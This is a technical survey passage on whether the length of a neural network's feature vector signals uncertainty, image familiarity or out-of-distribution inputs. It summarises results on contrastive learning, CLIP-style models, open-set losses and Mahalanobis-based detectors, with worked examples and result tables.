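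In the first comparison, a network trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly smaller feature norms on average for CIFAR-10 test pictures than for the training pictures, and much smaller norms for CIFAR-100 pictures. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern. Both datasets consist of tiny colour photos, so a difference in resolution can't explain the gap between them. The training and test pictures show the same kinds of object equally clearly, so the small drop from one to the other must come from the network having trained on one set and not the other.

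Next they checked whether the norm predicts accuracy. They sorted the pictures into 20 groups by norm and measured the accuracy, within each group, of a classifier that labels a picture by its nearest neighbours in cosine similarity. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm for both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The classifier doesn't use the norm, so the directions of the short vectors must have been less reliable.

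Average accuracy can rise steadily with the norm even when the norm is a weak signal for individual pictures. Suppose a classifier gets 80% right among the half of pictures with smaller norms and 90% right among the half with larger norms. If we know only which half a picture is in, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is just 0.60.

Draganov and colleagues also compared norms with human labels. For the CIFAR training pictures, each labelled by several people, the consensus label was more often correct when the norm was larger. For the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which had about 50 human labels each, they measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.33 when 45 people say "cat" and 5 say "dog". Pictures with larger norms had lower entropy.

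The networks never trained on labels, so neither the crowd's hesitation nor its mistakes could have affected the embeddings. The link must come from the pictures themselves, so conflicting labels, the cause Scott and colleagues proposed, can't explain the result here. Unusual pictures may contain fewer of the patterns the network has learned, as in Dietterich and Guyer's account of classifiers. In each class, the longest embeddings belonged to typical examples and the shortest to obscure pictures that are hard to identify, which fits either a clarity or a familiarity explanation.

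Long embeddings change direction slowly during training, so the norm also affects what these networks learn. Draganov and colleagues multiplied each picture's gradient by its embedding's norm, which cancels part of the slowdown. This raised SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 56.5% to 61.3% on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, but only from 85.2% to 86.5% on the ordinary version. SimSiam did not train successfully with this change, but dividing all its initial weights by 9, which shortens the embeddings at the start, raised its accuracy on the unequal version from 47.0% to 61.7%.

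### Predicting the concentration directly

To get a concentration that reflects a picture's real ambiguity, a network can output it as a separate number. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) do this in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* with a loss called MCInfoNCE. The network outputs a direction and a concentration for each picture, which together define a distribution. The training program draws 512 samples from each distribution, computes the usual InfoNCE fraction for each set of samples and takes the logarithm of the average.

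They prove that the loss is lowest when the network has recovered the true distribution of each picture's possible meanings, including the right concentration, apart from a rotation of the whole sphere. The proof assumes that

- the true distributions are von Mises–Fisher,
- meanings are spread evenly over the sphere,
- the meanings of matching pictures lie close together, with a fixed spread, and
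- the number of non-matching pictures grows without limit.

No comparable proof exists for the norm under ordinary InfoNCE. This loss doesn't depend on the norm, so minimizing it can't determine how long a vector should be.

In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty scores still work on new kinds of images. They trained networks on ImageNet with eleven methods, then tested them on birds, cars and online products without further training. An embedding counted as correct if its nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. They measured the AUROC, the chance that an incorrect embedding got a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

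All the methods did poorly. MCInfoNCE scored 0.569 and a network that learned to predict its own loss scored 0.568, while a network trained on the test classes themselves reached 0.68. Plain InfoNCE, which used the norm as its confidence score, was one of the two baselines that the paper describes as failing. Scores on ImageNet itself were mostly above 0.7, but they were almost uncorrelated with scores on the new datasets (rank correlation 0.09).

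This is a much harder test than Draganov and colleagues' comparisons, because every test picture is unfamiliar and the score has to rank them against one another. The paper also defines InfoNCE's uncertainty as the norm itself, which would make long vectors uncertain, the opposite of the usual reading. If this is more than a slip in notation, the test lowered the norm's score for working as expected. The result is therefore weak evidence against the norm, but it suggests that even purpose-built scores transfer badly.

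### CLIP and other vision-language models

Vision-language models use one network for pictures and another for text, and both networks map into the same space. These models can classify a picture without training on the classes. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a pizza" for each class, and the model picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's. Many people use these models on data very unlike any single training set, so a warning signal that needs almost no extra computation would be useful.

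*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the norm with several alternatives. One is the paper's own method, RepVLM, which estimates the density of embeddings around a new one. It trains a small network on up to a million pictures and captions from the web to turn an even spread of points on the sphere into the distribution of real embeddings, then uses the network to compute the density at any point. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the embedding changes.

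They used each score to reject the most uncertain pictures, from none up to 90%, and measured accuracy on the rest. They report the accuracy on the final 10% and S, the rank correlation between the share rejected and the accuracy. An S of 1 means that accuracy rose at every step, however slightly. The published values fit a calculation over ten rejection levels. Across ten levels, a score that raises accuracy evenly from 60.0% to 60.9% would get an S of 1, while one that raises it from 60% to 90% but dips slightly at the last level could get 0.988. S is therefore a poor guide to how useful a score is, and the accuracies matter more.

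The table gives the results for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP. The density estimates come from a web dataset called Conceptual Captions.

| Dataset | Norm: accuracy on last 10% | Norm: S | Dropout: accuracy on last 10% | Density: accuracy on last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.81 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 0.934 | 1.00 | 0.877 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.95 | 0.814 | 0.873 |
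| ObjectNet (odd poses and settings) | 0.676 | 1.00 | 0.543 | 0.746 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.755 | 0.43 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.664 | 1.00 | 0.614 | 0.656 |

The norm beat dropout on three datasets and lost on the other three, even though dropout takes ten times as much computation as a single run of the model. The norm also beat the density estimate on Food101 and, narrowly, on ImageNet-Sketch. Its worst result was on ImageNet-R, where accuracy on the 10% of pictures with the largest norms was 13 points lower than on the 10% that the density estimate ranked highest. This may be because ImageNet-R mixes many artistic styles. If style itself shifts the norm, the norm could rank pictures well within one style but badly across several. That would fit the good result on ImageNet-Sketch, which has only one style, but it is a guess.

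Ju and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss. Each cell below gives accuracy on the last 10%, with S in brackets.

| Dataset and score | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, norm | 0.672 (0.81) | 0.845 (1.00) | 0.863 (1.00) |
| ImageNet, density | 0.733 (0.99) | 0.885 (1.00) | 0.789 (−0.69) |
| CIFAR-100, norm | 0.806 (0.95) | 0.914 (1.00) | 0.725 (−0.59) |
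| CIFAR-100, density | 0.873 (1.00) | 0.970 (1.00) | 0.787 (0.92) |
| ImageNet-R, norm | 0.755 (0.43) | 0.962 (1.00) | 0.971 (1.00) |
| ImageNet-R, density | 0.885 (1.00) | 0.965 (1.00) | 0.961 (1.00) |

With the larger CLIP model, the norm had an S of 1 and beat dropout on all six datasets. Its failure on ImageNet-R was therefore a weakness of the smaller model, not a general problem with using the norm on artistic pictures. With SigLIP, the norm beat dropout on five of the six datasets but mostly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

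These results suggest that the norm and the density estimate each carry some information the other doesn't, which counts against the idea that the norm measures how densely training pictures fill a region. With SigLIP on ImageNet, rejecting pictures by density mostly lowered accuracy, while rejecting them by norm raised it at every step. On CIFAR-100 the reverse happened. The difference is plausible because RepVLM scales every embedding to length 1 before estimating density, so the two scores can be related only through whatever link training creates between length and direction.

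The comparison is indirect because it measures how well each score predicts errors, not how well the two scores agree. RepVLM also estimates density from a sample of web pictures that may differ from the model's training data. Neither familiarity nor density necessarily predicts errors. Ju and colleagues suggest that mistakes on ordinary datasets often come from confusing similar classes, not from a lack of training pictures. A model trained on thousands of photos of two similar dog breeds may therefore give both long vectors and still confuse them.

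Rejecting images by norm therefore requires labelled examples from the user's own task to check that it works there. With SigLIP, tests on the other five datasets would have wrongly suggested that it works on CIFAR-100.

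## Do unfamiliar inputs get smaller norms?

In many image classifiers, pictures of things absent from the training data get shorter feature vectors on average than familiar pictures. How well the norm detects unfamiliar pictures varies widely. On one ordinary classifier of small photos, the norm separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. A network of the same design with a different last layer and training loss reached 0.90. The result also depends on which layer's features are used to compute the norm.

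Out-of-distribution detection scores each input and rejects those that fall under a threshold. Many of the methods below need no retraining because they compute the score from an already trained classifier.

### Why the top softmax probability is a weak detector

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". Rejecting inputs with a low top probability therefore works only if the network spreads probability over many classes when a picture is unfamiliar, and often it doesn't. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on handwritten digits and then showed it characters from the Devanagari script. The network gave most of the characters a high probability of being some digit. With a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the characters, it accepted and correctly labelled 8% of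 the digits.

Because softmax ignores the overall size of the logits, it can also rank images in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, two of them similar dog breeds. A clear photo of one breed might get logits of 10 for both breeds and 0 for the rest, giving a top probability of 0.5. An unfamiliar object might get a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the others, giving a top probability of 0.94. The unfamiliar object has the higher top probability, but the dog correctly has the higher maximum logit.

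*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the largest logit as a baseline for classifiers with many classes, where it does better than the top probability. Zhang and Xiang tested both scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Switching from the top probability to the largest logit raised the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.866. The feature norm multiplies every logit, so the norm seemed a likely cause of the gain.

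### Unknown inputs near the origin

Dhamija and colleagues used a network with two-dimensional feature vectors, so they could plot each image as a point. The digits formed lobes stretching away from the origin, and unknown characters tended to lie closer to it. The mean norm was 95 for digits and 32 for unknown inputs, with standard deviations of 27 and 18. If both groups' norms were normally distributed, the norm alone would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.97.

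They then trained networks to widen this gap, using "background" pictures that belong to none of the known classes. Their Entropic Open-Set loss is ordinary cross-entropy for known pictures. For background pictures it is the average of −ln(p) over all the classes, which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. If the last layer has no biases, a zero feature vector minimizes the background loss because it makes every logit zero. A long vector perpendicular to every class weight vector does the same. The larger network in the paper has ten classes and 1,024-dimensional feature vectors, so the vectors that give zero logits form a subspace of at least 1,014 dimensions.

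The Objectosphere loss closes this gap by adding a penalty on the norm itself:

- known picture: λ × (ξ − norm)² if the norm is below ξ, otherwise 0
- background picture: λ × norm²

Here ξ is a minimum norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If ξ is 50, a digit with a norm of 40 and a letter with a norm of 10 each add 100λ to the loss, and a digit with a norm of 60 adds nothing. The paper proves that, with this penalty, the loss for a background picture has a single minimum, at the zero vector.

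The table shows the results for the small network, with handwritten letters as the background pictures. The last column is the share of digits that the network accepts and labels correctly when it wrongly accepts 1% of Devanagari characters.

| Training loss | Mean norm, digits | Mean norm, unknown inputs | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 7.8% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 95.8% |
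| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 96.6% |

Most of the gain came without the norm penalty. The penalty mattered more in a larger test, in which a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was shown pictures of house numbers. At the same 1% error rate, ordinary softmax classified 46% of the known pictures correctly, the entropic loss 43% and Objectosphere 51%. Multiplying Objectosphere's probability by the feature norm raised this to 55%, so the norm contained information that the probability lacked.

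This kind of training depends on the choice of background pictures. Training with letters protected the digit network against CIFAR photos, but training with CIFAR photos did not protect it against letters. Letters resemble digits, so the network learns from them where the difficult boundary between digits and other inputs lies.

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the clustering that doesn't need background pictures. Before training, a randomly initialised network puts all inputs close to one point in feature space. Each training update moves a picture's feature vector by an amount that depends on how similar its gradients are to those of the training pictures. This is the shared-weight effect described earlier, applied to a whole network. So familiar pictures move far from the starting point, while unfamiliar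 ones stay near it. If that point is close to the origin, unfamiliar pictures have small norms.

Their score is an image's distance from the starting point, which they estimate as the average feature vector of random-noise images. In a face network, the pictures nearest this point were not faces at all, and those further out were face-like objects, then poor photos of faces, then good ones. The same distance therefore tracked both familiarity and image quality, which helps explain why the norm seems to measure both. The method did about 5 points better than its rivals on large face datasets. However, it combined several layers using weights fitted on 1,000 examples each of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and a deployed system wouldn't have the unfamiliar examples.

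### The norm in novelty and open-set scores

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, used the norm in a detector that needs no class labels. They train a network contrastively and score a new picture as

score = (cosine similarity to the nearest training picture) × (norm of the embedding)

Their intuition is that training lengthens the embeddings of familiar pictures because this is an easy way to align two altered copies of a picture. Scaling an embedding doesn't change its cosine with another embedding, so the argument also assumes that the difference between the copies stays about the same size. Suppose two embeddings share a part of length 1 and deviate from it sideways by 0.5 in opposite directions, so the angle between them is 53 degrees. If the shared part grows to 5 and the deviations don't change, the angle falls to 11 degrees.

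In one test, the network trains on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as ships, and has to flag pictures of the other nine. CSI's average AUROC was 0.943, against 0.901 for the best earlier method. CSI also treats rotated copies as different pictures and trains the network to recognise the rotation, so this result doesn't show how much the norm contributed.

Open-set recognition asks a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject everything else. Zhang and Xiang summarise the main finding of *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* (Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2021) as a strong correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the ability to reject unknown ones. With longer training, better augmentation and a stronger network, even scoring inputs by their top softmax probability matched the best methods of the time.

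According to an appendix to that paper, cross-entropy maximises the norms of familiar pictures. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this can't be the general explanation. When they trained with weight decay, feature norms fell overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures remained. Cross-entropy could still explain the relative norms, though, as with SimCLR's shrinking norms.

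### Choosing a layer with jigsaw puzzles

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the last block of layers can be the wrong place to measure the norm. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar pictures activated the last block about as strongly as familiar ones did, but activated the block before it much less strongly. They attribute this to overconfidence, since cross-entropy pushes the final features to be large.

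A block outputs a feature map with many channels. Each channel is a small grid recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The method sets negative values to zero, takes the Euclidean norm of each channel's grid and averages these norms over the channels. The paper calls this average FeatureNorm.

FeatureNorm differs from the norm of the usual feature vector, which in a ResNet contains only the average of each grid. A 2 × 2 grid with one value of 4 and three zeros has an average of 1 and a norm of 4. A grid of four 1s has the same average but a norm of 2. For the same average, FeatureNorm is therefore larger when a pattern appears strongly in one place, and averaging removes that difference.

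To choose the block, the program cuts each training picture into nine tiles and shuffles them into a puzzle. The puzzle keeps the colours and textures but destroys the object, so it serves as an unfamiliar picture and no real ones are needed. For every block, the program divides the FeatureNorm of each original by that of its puzzle and averages these ratios. It picks the block with the highest average, then uses the FeatureNorm at that block to accept or reject new inputs.

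On CIFAR-10, the method selected the next-to-last block of two networks and the third-to-last layer of another. On ImageNet, it selected the next-to-last block of ResNet-50 and the last block of VGG16 and MobileNetV3. The next table gives AUROC, with FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted) in brackets, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar pictures for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The best rival is the one with the lowest FPR95. Energy adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm. ODIN uses a high temperature and small changes to the pixels, and ReAct clips unusually large activations.

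| Training data, network | Top probability | Best rival | FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.919 (51%) | ODIN 0.940 (29%) | 0.944 (26%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.918 (41%) | Energy 0.920 (29%) | 0.973 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.887 (65%) | Energy 0.917 (46%) | 0.912 (39%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.820 (67%) | Energy with ReAct 0.930 (31%) | 0.916 (35%) |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.812 (69%) | Energy 0.881 (54%) | 0.941 (28%) |
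| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.816 (68%) | ODIN 0.893 (49%) | 0.903 (36%) |

FeatureNorm beat the top probability in every row and usually beat the best competing method. The large gain on VGG16 probably comes from measuring the norm before averaging over positions. It can't come from skipping the last block, because the method selected that block for VGG16.

Behind these averages, the results differ widely between datasets. With the ResNet18, FeatureNorm wrongly accepted 7% of house-number pictures, compared with 30% for Energy, but 63% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 44% for Energy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. Plain images such as house numbers activate few filters in most blocks, while busy images activate many in the early blocks, and a shallow network has too few later blocks to filter them out. FeatureNorm partly measures how much detail a picture contains,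 so it works best when the unfamiliar pictures are plain.

The order of operations inside a block also matters. A ResNet applies batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data, after the convolution. Moving it before the convolution lowered the ResNet18's average FPR95 from 26% to 21%.

In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced the last block's norm with the chosen block's norm in existing detectors. On the ResNet18, Energy's FPR95 fell from 30% to 18%, which was better than FeatureNorm alone. On the WideResNet, it fell only from 29% to 24%, while FeatureNorm alone reached 14%. Combining the norm with angles can therefore work better or worse than using the norm alone, depending on how good the angles are.

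### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues set out to explain why the norm works. Their result concerns the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise.

For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on or off. With that pattern fixed, all the layers above a given layer are equivalent to a single matrix with one row of weights per class, and multiplying this matrix by the layer's activations gives the logits. The "hidden classifier" replaces every positive weight in the matrix with +1 and every other weight with −1, so it scores each class by adding or subtracting each activation.

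Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 0, 2, 1) and the signs for "dog" are (+, −, +, +). The dog score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is the L1 norm. If the last sign were wrong, the score would be 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. In general, for every class,

0 ≤ L1 norm − hidden score ≤ 2 × (largest activation) × (number of mismatched signs)

A mismatch is a unit that is on where the sign is −1, or off where it is +1. The example has one mismatch, so the bound is 6, while the actual gap is 2. When the signs for the correct class match the on/off pattern exactly, the L1 norm equals that class's hidden score. Park and colleagues call this score the classifier's confidence.

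The proof needs several conditions:

- Training has to align the correct class's signs with the activations, and turn every other class's signs more than 90 degrees away from them.
- The biases must not do most of the classifying.
- To conclude that unfamiliar pictures have smaller norms, the hidden classifier must give them lower confidence than every familiar picture, by a margin that depends on the mismatches.

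The equality follows almost directly from arithmetic, because a signed sum of non-negative numbers is largest when every sign is a plus. The hidden classifier's weights also change from picture to picture, so it isn't a classifier in the usual sense. The last condition assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, because it requires the network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and an overconfident network violates it.

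In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, the mismatches became rarer and the gap between norm and confidence shrank. When the hidden confidence was used directly to detect unfamiliar inputs on a ResNet-18, it had an average AUROC of 0.942, against 0.924 for the L1 norm. The norm therefore seems to be a slightly worse substitute for the hidden confidence that takes little compute.

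The argument doesn't necessarily hold for the Euclidean norm used elsewhere, because the L1 and Euclidean norms can rank pictures in opposite orders. A vector with a single activation of 10 has a norm of 10 under both, while a vector with 100 activations of 0.5 has an L1 norm of 50 but a Euclidean norm of 5.

### What the labels have to do with it

If the norm is a classifier's confidence, any set of labels that makes the network tell pictures apart should lead to smaller norms for unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of five labelling schemes: the real classes, a separate label for each picture, a separate label shared by each picture and its altered copies, random labels of 0 or 1, and the same label for everything.

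The norm separated unfamiliar pictures from the training pictures under every scheme except the last, even with random labels. But with random labels, or with separate labels and no altered copies, it largely failed to separate unfamiliar pictures from test pictures of the same ten classes. Those networks had memorised individual pictures, so they responded to a new photo of a ship in nearly the same way as to a picture of something else. The norm separated test pictures from unfamiliar ones only when the training pictures sharing a label had something real in common.

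An input's familiarity therefore depends on what the network had to learn to tell its training pictures apart, as well as on what the training set contained.

### Counting inactive units

Training should switch some units on for a familiar picture and others off. The L1 norm registers only the units that are on, because an inactive ReLU unit contributes zero whether the network turned it off for a good reason or not. Park and colleagues therefore divide by the number of active units:

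negative-aware norm (NAN) = L1 norm / number of active units

For ReLU units, the negative-aware norm is the average activation among the units that are on. Suppose a familiar picture has 100 active units averaging 2, and an unfamiliar one has 250 averaging 0.8. Both have an L1 norm of 200, but their negative-aware norms are 2 and 0.8.

Park and colleagues found more active units for unfamiliar pictures, which seems to contradict Dietterich and Guyer's finding that novel objects activate fewer. Both findings can be true if unfamiliar pictures produce many weak activations and few strong ones, because Park and colleagues counted every activation above zero, while Dietterich and Guyer used a threshold of 1.

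How much the correction helps depends heavily on the layer. The table shows average AUROC for the usual feature vector and for a hidden layer in the projection head, a small network that contrastive methods add on top of the main network.

| Training data, layer | L1 norm | Negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual feature vector | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, projection head | 0.924 | 0.949 |
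| ImageNet, usual feature vector | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, projection head | 0.580 | 0.923 |

Dividing the norm by the number of active units changes almost nothing on the usual feature vector, but in the ImageNet projection head it turns a nearly useless score into a good one, mostly because of the count. Over a wider set of seven test collections, the count alone had an AUROC of 0.844, the L1 norm 0.604 and the two combined 0.874. Calling the combined score a norm detector is a stretch, since much of its success comes from the number of active units rather than their size.

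In that ImageNet test, with a ResNet-50 and four collections of unfamiliar pictures, the negative-aware norm had an AUROC of 0.923 and an FPR95 of 32%. The top probability scored 0.869 and 50%. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training pictures in feature space, scored 0.903 and 44%. ViM, which combines the logits with how far a feature vector lies from the directions common in training, scored 0.919 and 37%. The negative-aware norm did worse on pictures of textures, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.970 for SSD, a distance-based method.

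Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect by norm in vision transformers, because the final vector passes through layer normalisation, which rescales it and can cancel the information in its norm. Park and colleagues had to train a small extra ReLU layer on top of a frozen ViT-B/16. With it, the negative-aware norm scored 0.856, level with KNN's 0.859 and slightly above the top probability's 0.833. The Euclidean norm of the extra layer's output scored 0.797 and the L1 norm 0.638, both below the top probability.

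### Norm or angle?

Zhang and Xiang tested whether the feature norm explains why the largest logit is good at detecting unfamiliar pictures. If biases are ignored and the class weight vectors have nearly equal lengths, ranking pictures by the largest logit amounts to ranking them by the feature norm times the largest cosine. They scored pictures with each factor separately, using a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and six collections of unfamiliar pictures. They also varied the classifier, which was either linear (using dot products) or cosine (using only angles), and the loss. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, and center loss adds a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class average. The last column shows how much the vectors of one class spread out relative to the distances between classes.

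| Classifier and loss | Norm | Cosine | Largest logit | Spread within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 0.569 | 0.818 | 0.810 | 3,778 |
| Linear, focal | 0.439 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 4,115 |
| Linear, center | 0.649 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 2,106 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 0.764 | 0.841 | 0.825 | 396 |
| Cosine, focal | 0.699 | 0.909 | 0.834 | 554 |
| Cosine, center | 0.899 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 251 |

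For an ordinary classifier, nearly all of the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from the cosine, and multiplying it by the norm makes detection slightly worse. With focal loss and a linear classifier, the norm's AUROC is below 0.5, so an unfamiliar picture had a longer feature vector than a familiar one more often than not. This undermines the idea that the largest logit works better than the top probability because it keeps the norm. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also argues that the cosine alone can maintain performance. Its method gets better results by replacing the class weight vectors with the average feature vector of each class.

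The result reverses in the last row. With a cosine classifier and center loss, the norm is by far the better signal, and the cosine is worse than in any other row. So the answer depends on the training, and the most useful norms come from networks whose predictions ignore the norm. Scott and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the norm to separate right answers from wrong ones. Haas (2023) also saw it in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*. When he scaled feature vectors to a fixed length during training but not at test time, the norm became a good measure of uncertainty, much better than after ordinary training. *T2FNorm* (2024) also normalises features in training and scores inputs with the unnormalised ones.

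Zhang and Xiang explain this with Ranjan and colleagues' diagnosis for faces, that ordinary training lengthens the vectors of easy pictures and neglects hard ones, which leaves the norms of familiar pictures widely scattered. If familiar pictures had norms around 10 and unfamiliar ones around 7, both following bell curves, the AUROC would be 0.76 with a standard deviation of 3 in each group and 0.98 with a standard deviation of 1. The table fits this explanation well, because the less a network's features spread within classes, the higher the norm's AUROC, without exception. But the table covers only six networks on one dataset, and its measure of spread includes directions as well as lengths.

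The largest logit weights the norm and the cosine equally, so Zhang and Xiang also add the two with an adjustable weight, tuned on random noise. This raised the AUROC of the ordinary network from 0.810 to 0.823. Another version, which takes more computation, trains two networks, one with focal loss for the cosine and one with center loss for the norm. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the pair scored 0.932. The norm from the center-loss network alone scored 0.924, the cosine from the focal-loss network 0.911, and the largest logit of an ordinary network 0.866. Accuracy on the known classes stayed at about 72%. Someone who can retrain the network can therefore get a strong detector from the norm alone, with little extra computation.

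### Where norm scores rank now

The best figures for norm scores come from the papers that proposed them, published in 2022 and 2023. More recent comparisons can leave out the plain feature norm. *CADRef* (2025), for example, compares nine detectors, including the top probability, the largest logit, Energy, ReAct and ViM, on two ImageNet tests, but does not include the plain norm. It is therefore unclear how the plain norm ranks against the detectors of 2025 and 2026.

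Recent work mostly uses the norm as one component of a detection method. The baselines in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) include the largest logit, which contains the norm as a factor, and a version of KNN that scales every vector to length 1, which discards the norm. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) feeds the norm and other scores into a second classifier, on the grounds that a single score is unsuitable for datasets with very many classes.

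*Mahalanobis++* (2025) is the most direct challenge. It finds that in several models the Mahalanobis distance to the class averages depends strongly on the norm, with shorter vectors looking more familiar. Halving the length of the unfamiliar pictures' vectors made the detector accept all of them. Scaling all vectors to a common length before measuring distance improved detection considerably. The paper also reports that its results conflict with the basic assumption behind detectors such as the negative-aware norm. It suggests that these detectors may need special training, which fits Zhang and Xiang's results.

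Distance detectors and norm detectors thus make opposite mistakes on short vectors, which is a reason to combine them. Park and colleagues divide the distance by the negative-aware norm, so a short vector counts as further away. On ImageNet, this raised KNN's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.930 and cut its FPR95 from 44% to 29%.

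## When does a large norm mislead?

In many pretrained ImageNet classifiers, photographs of unknown objects have longer feature vectors than photographs of known ones, so a detector that treats long vectors as familiar would tend to accept the unknown objects. A long vector can also come from extreme pixel values or blank background, and some classes have longer vectors than others regardless of how clear the picture is. Several of these problems have simple fixes.

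### The training recipe can reverse the pattern

*Mahalanobis++* found that photographs from NINCO, a collection cleaned of ImageNet classes, often had larger norms than ImageNet pictures, both in models pretrained on a larger collection and in models without pretraining. Noise and single-colour images mostly had smaller norms, so a test that used only noise would make the norm look like a good detector of unfamiliar inputs. The paper notes that the evidence for smaller norms on unfamiliar inputs, including the work behind the negative-aware norm, comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

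A model's architecture isn't enough to predict its feature norms. Four ViT-B/16 models that were trained differently had very different norm distributions. The norms varied strongly within and between classes in three of the models and very little in the fourth, which used a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation known as augreg. A related model, augreg2, starts from an augreg checkpoint and differs only in the last stage of training, which used a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate on ImageNet (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms vary widely, so fine-tuning can change what a norm means without hurting accuracy.

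### Why short vectors can look familiar to a distance detector

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a feature vector z lies from each class average μ:

squared distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how much training pictures vary around their class averages in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where training pictures vary a lot. The detector rejects a picture if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold.

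Multiplying z by a factor a, without turning it, changes the squared distance to

a² × zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2a × zᵀΣ⁻¹μ + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

When a is large, the first term dominates and the picture looks unfamiliar. When a is zero, only the last term remains, the squared distance from the class average to the origin. Averaged over the training set, a picture's squared distance to its own class average equals the number of entries in the feature vector (1,024 for SwinV2-B, a vision transformer tested in the paper). If the class average's squared distance to the origin is smaller than this number, a vector of zeros looks more typical than the average training picture.

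Suppose feature vectors have 1,000 entries, one class average has length 20, and training pictures vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A threshold of about 1,075 accepts 95% of the pictures in this class. Now take an unfamiliar picture whose vector is at right angles to the class average:

| Vector | Norm | Squared distance | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar picture | 37 | 1,000 | Yes |
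| Unfamiliar picture | 40 | 2,000 | No |
| The same, doubled | 80 | 6,800 | No |
| The same, halved | 20 | 800 | Yes |
| All zeros | 0 | 400 | Yes |

The Mahalanobis detector for the SwinV2-B model had an FPR95 of 58% on NINCO. Doubling the length of the NINCO feature vectors reduced this to zero. Halving their length, or shrinking it to zero, made the detector accept every NINCO image.

Differences in norm between classes add to the problem. A class with long feature vectors usually also has a wide spread, which inflates the shared covariance Σ and makes distances to compact classes too short.

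### Dividing by the norm

*Mahalanobis++* fixes this by scaling every vector to length 1, then computing the class averages and Σ from the scaled vectors. Multiplying the original vector by a positive constant then no longer changes its distance. In the example above, the unfamiliar picture's squared distance would be roughly 2,000 at any nonzero original length, while the familiar picture's would stay near 1,000.

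The table shows the share of NINCO pictures that the detector wrongly accepted, so lower is better:

| Model | Raw vectors | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Average of 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Scaling reduced the average error over five collections of unfamiliar images from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were augreg models, whose norms already varied little. In a test on 17 types of noise and other simple artificial images, the detector without scaling wrongly accepted more than a tenth of the images for 5 types with a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP model. With scaling, it did so for none.

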